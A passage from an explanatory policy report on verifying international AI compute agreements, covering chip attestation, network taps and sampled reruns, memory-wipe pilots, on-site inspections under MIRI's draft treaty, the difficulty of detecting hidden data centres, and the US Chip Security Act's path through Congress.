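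Attestation between rivals also requires the verifier to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, a weakness that better engineering might not remove. Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Trust is much less of a problem for a domestic regulator dealing with a cloud company, since both may already rely on Nvidia. Ansari therefore rates attestation with existing commercial features as near-term, and attestation that could withstand a hostile state as needing research.

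### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

If neither side trusts the AI chips, the verifier can leave them alone and watch the cables. A network tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes how taps could produce evidence without handing over the data itself:

1. The operator declares what the data centre is running, including the code, data and models.
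2. Taps record the traffic and compute a hash of each message, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. The verifier receives the signed and dated hashes, and the operator keeps the messages.
3. Some time later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the original messages into a secure facility, where computers confirm that they match the hashes and run the declared program again on the recorded inputs.
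5. The facility reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the new outputs match the recorded ones.

The operator cannot replace a message after the verifier has selected it, because the replacement would have a different hash. The operator also does not have to trust the tap, because it can attach its own passive splitter to the tap's output and check that only hashes are leaving.

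The chance of catching a violation depends on how many messages it involves. If the verifier checks each message with probability p, a cheat who produces n forbidden messages escapes with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the verifier checks one message in 10,000:

| Forbidden messages | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching sustained violations, such as a large secret training run that uses the monitored cables, but poor at catching a few forbidden requests to a permitted model. *Fides*, an open-source simulation of this kind of monitoring, shows a similar pattern. A simulated device that hides one training step in each period of otherwise honest work has about a 46% chance of being caught in any one period and a more than 99.7% chance of being caught at least once in ten. However, the arithmetic assumes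 that a forbidden message always fails the check, and a clever cheater would try to make it pass.

Network taps look affordable. Cankaya estimates that tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the site's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. The estimate for optical taps on the much busier internal network is 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million. Stock exchanges already use taps that can read and time-stamp traffic at very high speeds. Copper cables, which connect chips within a rack, are harder to tap than optical fibre, and tapping them would require help from the makers of switches or signal-boosting chips.

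Taps at the edge would in principle be enough, since the operator's instructions and the results of the work all have to cross it. In practice, an operator could hide information in the precise timing of messages or in the spare fields of their headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to erase these signals, so that the results of secret work cannot leave and the work is useless. So far they have specified the gateway and estimated what a demonstration device would cost.

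### When a rerun matches, and when it doesn't

A rerun is useful only if the same inputs reliably give the same outputs. On AI chips they often don't, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, which can alter the next word a model produces. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for inference. The checker can also accept small differences, but each one gives a cheat a little room to hide information.

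Some mismatches will remain, and a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was a fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or cheating by the operator. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even rare faults would regularly produce suspicious results. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats each one as a breach, but if it accepts every excuse, cheats will blame malfunctions. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal fault rate in advance and to agree on how to investigate suspicious results.

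A match shows only that the declared program turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. Someone still has to decide whether that program is allowed. This is easy when the agreement lists approved models, because the verifier can compare fingerprints, but much harder when the operator may run its own code. Baker and colleagues call for ways to verify code deliberately made hard to understand, and for tests that detect code and data written to fool a partial rerun.

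The same problem is worse for training. In Jia and colleagues' proof of learning, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. The verifier repeats a few of the training steps between copies and checks that the results match the developer's claims. Shavit's extension would have firmware on the chips record fingerprints of the copies, which inspectors would later compare with the developer's account. Shavit left secure and efficient protocols for this to future work, and Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research. The AViD summary also describes assurance about training as a future direction, whereas inference has working prototypes.

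Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the rerun. They let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, so nobody would have to bring confidential data to a shared facility. Producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself. The gap has narrowed over the past two years, and Cankaya keeps these proofs as a backup in case they become practical.

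### The 2026 pilots

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of the recording-and-rerunning method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for checking a model's outputs despite small differences between runs. Amodo has published tests of one component, the memory wipe, but apparently no results from the complete system are public yet.

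Wiping memory matters because taps observe only data in transit. Chips could do secret work between declared jobs and keep the results in memory until they could send them out. Clearing the memory at intervals would erase those results, but an untrusted machine might only pretend to do so. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine must fill its entire memory with data generated from it. The verifier then requests the contents of random locations and allows very little time for an answer. A machine that had kept a secret model would lack room for some of the data and would have to recompute it on demand, delaying its answer.

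The data must therefore take longer to recompute than the time allowed. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, and its processor could compute 40,900 hashes in that time. It arranged the data in main memory so that recomputing any requested piece would take at least 65,536 hashes.

From these tests, Amodo estimates that filling the working memory of one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would bring the total to about 24 hours, which is too long for a daily wipe. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, and a GB200 system can have 15 terabytes. To avoid this delay, Amodo is looking at writing to several disks at once and at data centres that keep their storage separate from the processors. These time estimates replace earlier ones that left out part of the security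 requirement, and they don't include the time for the random requests.

The pilot by Lucid Computing, a startup, puts more emphasis on adversarial testing. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The system will check where the chips are, whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. It combines attestation with power and network measurements, so an attacker who defeats one source of evidence still has to defeat the others.

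The institute's own team will try to break the system by replacing firmware, forging attestations, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the machines. The team writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the two organisations agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. Public demonstrations of location checks have lacked this kind of hostile test. Lucid has published the plan for the 18-month project but apparently no results yet.

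One of the targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful on 16 chips, but the same margin on a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, far more than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale use. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and calls scaling it to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem.

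### How far each method has come

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several appear at more than one level of readiness because an easy version exists alongside a harder one:

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Denial of cloud access; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
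| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; software location checks; chip registry | Attestation with commercial security features | Limits on networks between chips, using external equipment; wider controls on chipmaking |
| Requires R&D | On-chip metering | Workload attestation on AI chips; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
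| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Network limits built into chips; remote disablement, on political grounds |

Most of the top row consists of records, administrative rules and in-person visits. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, which Ansari considers among the most important mechanisms for a treaty, are still at the research stage. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the table could be too pessimistic if unpublished prototypes exist.

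The table also has no separate entry for network taps, which are central to Amodo's pilot. Taps can be installed in existing data centres, so the slow progress of metering doesn't delay them. Someone who looked only at on-chip mechanisms would underestimate what might soon be possible, although taps have their own unsolved problems.

Baker and colleagues organise the subject differently, into six "layers". A complete version of any layer could, they argue, verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover for one another's weaknesses. They also list what research each layer needs:

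| Layer | What it would do | Research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Ways to verify disguised code; checks that a chip matches its design; openly vetted security hardware, and its adoption by chipmakers |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Proof from traffic that only the declared work ran; suitable taps; small clusters that both sides can secure |
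| Analog sensors | Compare power use and similar measurements with the declared total | Tests for code and data that fool reruns; models of how much power a job should use; suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | None listed |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies and lies | None listed |
| National intelligence | Collect independent evidence | None listed |

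The last three entries don't mean those problems are solved. Baker and colleagues listed only selected challenges in unclassified research, and they consider the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers unclear. A whistleblower programme could start soon, but its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The three technical layers are probably less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse or rerun the work, so a flaw in that cluster could weaken two layers at once. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but they expect states could get around all three layers until the research makes substantial progress.

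### Engineering gaps and research gaps

For a narrow rule, such as one that allows a declared site to run only models from an approved list, most of the remaining work is engineering. The taps, hashes and reruns all exist in some form, but someone has to build them into one system, protect the servers that do the reruns, speed up the memory wipes and make sure no cable bypasses a tap. This work has barely begun. Lucid reports that a progress review by Amodo found significant advances in the underlying algorithms, but rated server security, installation checks and physical security as not on track. The review also found that efforts to test the rerunning method by attacking it had not started.

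Other gaps need new ideas, or at least evidence that existing ones work against an intelligent opponent. Nobody has shown how to recognise forbidden training when the owner disguises it, how to verify a large training run when the developer fakes the record, or how to prove that a finished chip contains no backdoor. Hidden signals are a partial exception, because a verifier may not have to eliminate them. Lucid aims only to measure and limit them, which could be enough if sending out the results of a secret training run would take years.

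Metering and FlexHEG require both engineering and research. Given a few years and a reason to do so, a chip company could probably build a meter that works as long as customers don't tamper with it. Building one that resists tampering by a state with its own laboratories is a research problem. Ansari would accept evidence of tampering instead, but that only helps if inspectors can visit and examine the chips.

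The rule negotiators choose affects how hard verification is technically. If they ban all training at the declared sites, the verifier can compare everything that runs there with a short list of approved programs and treat anything else as suspicious. If they allow training within limits, the verifier has to judge unfamiliar code from developers who may want to mislead it, and no one yet knows how to do that reliably without access to the developers' secrets.

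## Can inspectors stand in for hardware that does not exist yet?

A government that doesn't trust the data a foreign chip reports could send inspectors to examine the chip. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and read code before anyone invents a tamper-proof meter. The best argument that technology isn't holding back an agreement relies on such inspections. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans.

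### The argument in four steps

The argument combines the 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart with the draft treaty that Scher later wrote with other colleagues at MIRI:

1. **The ideal hardware is missing.** In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected chips that could securely prove their location to be at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and allowed another two to five years.
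2. **Physical access can replace it.** According to MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 report, published in March 2026, inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology.
3. **Access needs only consent.** Nobody has to invent anything to let an inspector through a door. The government that controls the building has to allow it.
4. **Consent is therefore what is missing.**

Few people dispute the first step. The second is weaker than it looks, because Scher and Thiergart wrote only that access can "often" substitute for technology. The conclusion holds only if access can replace every missing tool that an agreement needs.

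### What the inspectors would do

The draft treaty describes such a system in the most detail. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can go ahead if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve them in writing.

Each country gathers its chips into declared sites so that these limits can be enforced. This requirement applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would affect very few individuals. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

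Each country has 120 days to finish this work and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. That deadline looks optimistic, since the search for the smallest covered clusters is expected to take two years, according to an appendix to the same draft. Afterwards, owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

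Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the register. Cameras show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips between visits, and guards from both sides can watch what passes through the gates. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up the register and start counting chips in less than a year, and start jointly monitoring the gates in less than two. The main difficulty is that millions of chips already exist and no central authority has kept track of them.

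Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, even for someone standing beside them. The draft relies on declarations of work, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of a sample. Scher and Thiergart describe two other methods that use physical access.

One way inspectors could stand in for the missing hardware is to limit the cabling between chips. They could require an operator to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger updates that groups would have to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors can use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody has changed the cables, without seeing any code. However, the limit might also block permitted services that handle images or video.

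The other method gives inspectors temporary access to code. They read the code for one approved job while measuring the power it draws, and later compare new readings with that baseline. An owner who wants to cheat has to imitate that job's specific power pattern, which is harder than making training look roughly like inference. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about this method, although workload classifiers have not yet been shown to work against deceptive owners.

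Inspectors cannot fully stand in for the missing hardware. They cannot see a backdoor by looking at a server, so Scher and Thiergart think building a trusted facility for reruns might take years of collaboration. Ansari notes that physical inspection is also labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. The specialists Ansari cites say the most demanding form of AI audit, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

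If the verifier still cannot establish what a chip is doing, the draft requires its owner to power it down and inspectors to confirm that it stays off. This requires no new technology, so the second step of the argument holds for declared chips. Governments can always verify that a declared chip is not training a forbidden model, if only by confirming that it is off.

How many chips can stay on depends on how good the verification technology is. Scher and Thiergart regard a shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because AI systems might by then be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. An agreement could still work with poor verification methods, but its members would have to give up much more.

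### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

The draft's other weakness is that nobody can switch off a chip without first finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten highlight this by asking whether each of their three sub-problems gets harder as the compute threshold falls.

They call the first problem "escape from the control regime", meaning that someone uses a monitored chip for forbidden work. They consider it solvable because, as a last resort, the operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. A lower threshold raises the cost because more people could then break the rules, but the method still works because inspectors already monitor each chip individually.

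"Uncontrolled resource acquisition" means newly made chips end up outside the monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this solvable too, because few companies can make the parts. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory would also be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

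These two judgements are not independent support for the draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten follow Scher and colleagues in treating the draft's controls on monitored chips as sufficient, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They mainly contribute an analysis of "hidden capacity", the existing chips that nobody declares.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but only 15% are in facilities it has identified, which leaves about 17 million in unidentified buildings. Of the 20.2 million, 15.7 million have a known owner, so inspectors would at least know whom to ask about those. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving perhaps a million, which is their rough upper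 bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

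A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. In a test of automated detection by the researcher Joshua Clymer, the software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

The number of places to search also grows as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100s. Electricity records don't narrow the search much at that scale, because millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first. With a lower threshold, a smaller cluster is enough to break the rules, and satellites and power records miss smaller clusters.

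The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, Scher and colleagues give a similar figure. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### What a hidden cluster could do

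How much a cluster of that size matters depends on the threshold. The time it needs to complete a training run is

t = C / (N × r),

where C is the compute the run requires, N is the number of chips and r is the useful computing speed of each chip. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second in training, which they call realistic but optimistic. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would then reach the draft's limit in

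10^24 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

The draft has the lowest limit of the four proposals with thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. One of the others sets it at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The same calculation gives very different results for each:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
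| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police. A single cluster too small for satellites to find would need years to exceed it, which would give a whistleblower or an intelligence agency time to expose the project. But that limit also allows training runs a thousand times larger than the draft does. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, though it makes the agreement harder to verify, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

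A single breach of the lower limit would not necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect danger. But a hidden cluster could keep running, and in a year 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 300 times the limit.

A state could also combine several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, working on one training run. Each would draw about 6 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. If the distance between sites made the run 30% less efficient, a figure they use only for illustration, the 100,000 chips would still reach 10^27 FLOP in about five months. They would be a tenth of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for.

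The problem gets worse over time if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do in two years what 9,000 can do today, and a threshold meant to prevent the same capability would have to be nine times lower. A single breakthrough can also reduce the compute needed more suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of about seven.

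The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. These checks require even more access, to people as well as chips.

If governments do control new production, a cheat's hidden stock of AI chips would shrink over time, which helps the verifier. Nobody could add to the stock, and the chips are typically useful for only a few years. But better algorithms would make each remaining chip more valuable, so the danger from the stock would probably fade if the research ban held and might grow if it didn't.

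### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory through each sale rather than relying mainly on satellites, because they thought it would probably be too easy for a state to build secret data centres. Under the draft, inspectors could check samples of sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors. Even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

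That approach should work well for chips that someone lost track of or forgot to declare, but it works less well for chips deliberately removed from the records. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for the 20 hidden data centres in the earlier example.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a state could evade each method that a rival can use without its permission. The state could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant to disguise its energy use. It could also buy chips through shell companies and employ very few people to limit the number of potential whistleblowers.

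Some places to hide a data center are impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It concludes that the state could probably supply the power and cooling but would struggle with repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and fixing a faulty connection often means unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand. The state would have to either do very difficult maintenance underwater or install a huge number of spares. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings on land more likely.

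For sites like those, a verifier would depend heavily on insiders. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum. A large project needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals its work.

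Inspectors become useful again once a particular site is under suspicion. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal call for a "challenge inspection", up to 20 times a year. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. As the text stands, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and the other side might respond with sanctions or worse, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

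So the second step of MIRI's argument holds for declared chips but not for hidden ones. Consent doesn't solve this, because a government can sign the treaty and still keep a secret cluster. Better security features wouldn't help with chips sold without them. The verifier needs better ways of finding small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such methods are possible.

### The price of letting inspectors in

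The third step, that access needs only consent, is too simple because governments might accept one kind of check and reject another. A chip that answers a ping reveals roughly where it is. An inspector in the same building also sees how many chips there are, how the owner has connected them and how the site's security works, and may need to read the code as well. Using inspectors in place of missing hardware therefore gets around a technical gap but makes consent politically harder to obtain.

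MIRI largely accepts this in its own publications. It acknowledges that inspections would require a tighter and more detailed agreement, and expects "less costly tradeoffs" if researchers develop better methods in advance. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI code could become as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors who read it might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. Wasil and colleagues add that governments may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

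Governments least want inspectors at military and intelligence sites, many of which may have more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft allows these sites to admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated monitoring. But secure automated monitoring doesn't exist yet, and inspectors were supposed to substitute for it. The remaining option is to switch the chips off, which a military would be unlikely to accept.

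Suppose a government would accept a sealed device that reported only whether a site was training a large model, but would never accept foreign inspectors living there. It refuses to sign an agreement today, but would sign if engineers built the device. Technology is the binding constraint for that government, even though inspectors could have done the same job. MIRI's argument works only for governments that are willing to accept inspectors.

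Other researchers also link the available tools to what governments will agree to. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

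The main reply is that governments have accepted intrusive inspections before, and Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents. But some of those inspections were less intrusive than the ones AI would need. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors who monitored former missile factories stayed at the perimeter and could scan departing vehicles but not enter them. Scher and colleagues think perimeter checks on a data centre would provide only some clues about what is happening inside.

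The draft also lets a country that admits inspectors keep using its chips for permitted work. The most intrusive inspections are meant to be temporary. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, while the treaty's technical body developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow fewer visits. A government might accept foreign inspectors for a few years even if it would refuse to host them permanently, but it would need some reason to believe that the replacement hardware was coming.

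## Why has the United States not yet required chips to report their location?

Location checks are the most mature form of compute verification, and Congress can require them on exported American chips without any other government's agreement. The Chip Security Act would do roughly that, so it is a good test of the claim that compute verification lacks only political will. As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not law, almost nineteen months after members of the House introduced it. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but they had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

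### Nineteen months in Congress

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill in the House on 15 May 2025. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology in their AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Foster had said earlier that month that such technology was readily available, and independent technical experts told Reuters they agreed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, questioned the need for it. He told reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

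The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in late March 2026. It also advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. All three bills had significant bipartisan support in the committee, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted online by Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who supports them.

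Most bills that a committee approves never reach a vote of the full chamber. Supporters therefore tried to attach all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July senators planned to include them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators prepare before a floor debate. But that week Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran.

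By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on one text and get the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Scott first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

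Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that this was the last approval the negotiators needed. Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills and were expected to release the whole package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the president has to sign it.

The bill to require location checks had support in both parties from the start, so a shortage of votes doesn't seem to explain the delay. But a few people controlled whether it reached a vote, and it had to pass through a defence bill that had its own unrelated disputes. It was also considered alongside two bills that were more disruptive, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Negotiators cut the AI Overwatch Act's sales ban from two years to 18 months and softened the MATCH Act's limits on servicing equipment, so at least some of the bargaining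 had nothing to do with location checks.

Lobbying probably mattered too, although the best evidence concerns a different bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. That year's defence bill left it out. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation. The July news item reported significant opposition to the three 2026 bills across the technology industry, with lobbying that differed from bill to bill.

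### What the bill would require

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, described this one as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to". The version the House committee passed is looser. It would require exported chips to be covered by a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages at enough length to show how the bill would work, though Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise.

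The Commerce Department could fully comply with the law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman counts about four mechanisms, any one of which would satisfy the requirement, including ping-based location verification and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Commerce chooses among them after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The committee's version also gives the department more time and more freedom than the original did:

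| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that shows reliably whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Deadline for a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
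| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed this version in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030, if at all. Commerce could act sooner in both cases, and the negotiators may have changed the text since March.

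The first requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This wording protects companies from having to do the impossible. But a method that engineers perfected six months later would have to wait for the optional second stage, unless Commerce interpreted the wording broadly.

The reporting rule is stricter than the rest. Every case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted would have to be reported to BIS. This suits pings well, because an owner who unplugged a chip or delayed its replies would cause a reportable failure. The rule must allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due. This should reduce false alarms from network faults, though it also gives a smuggler extra time.

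### What industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, the month of the committee vote, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." These three complaints are not equally strong. The mandate would be new, and "untested" is largely fair because there has been no public test against people trying to defeat the tracking.

The association's objection that location verification is "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend against the committee's text, which allows audits as well as pings and covers only techniques that are already feasible. However, the association may have been responding to an earlier draft. The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days, and a company could reasonably have doubted that it could write, test and distribute new firmware for several generations of chips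 in that time.

Security is another concern, and R Street has warned about attacks on the chip's secure area. On-site audits would avoid that risk but would require sending people to every site.

Other objections are about money. A foreign customer may not want hardware that reports to the US government, and might buy from someone else. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged legislators to pass a defence bill that does not harm the AI chip industry. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

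Congress, like Nvidia, has good reason to worry about lost sales, because the United States can only impose conditions on chips that people want to buy. But for now, customers seem willing to accept a lot. Nvidia makes neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). It can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Neoclouds accept these terms because demand exceeds supply. They might be less willing to do so if chips were plentiful or a rival's were as good.

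Nvidia has also argued that there is little smuggling to stop. In October 2026 it called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has. The more than 450,000 chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025 equal about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia has a point that the share is small, but that is still a lot of chips for a country that cannot legally buy the best ones.

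### Foster's account

The most direct evidence that Nvidia considered the mandate feasible comes from Foster, who cosponsored the bill. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an interview with Foster that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this."

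Foster said that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in presenting it as easy to implement. It is also unclear what "this" covered. An engineer might say "of course" to reporting which country a cooperative customer's chip is in, but be much less confident about a chip whose owner has a laboratory and a reason to lie about its location. Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not already tracking its chips voluntarily if it could.

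The trade association represents many companies besides Nvidia, and some export-controlled chips lack the secure area that a firmware-based check needs. A mandate could therefore be simple for Nvidia but expensive for a smaller competitor, so even a completely accurate account would not show that the association was dishonest.

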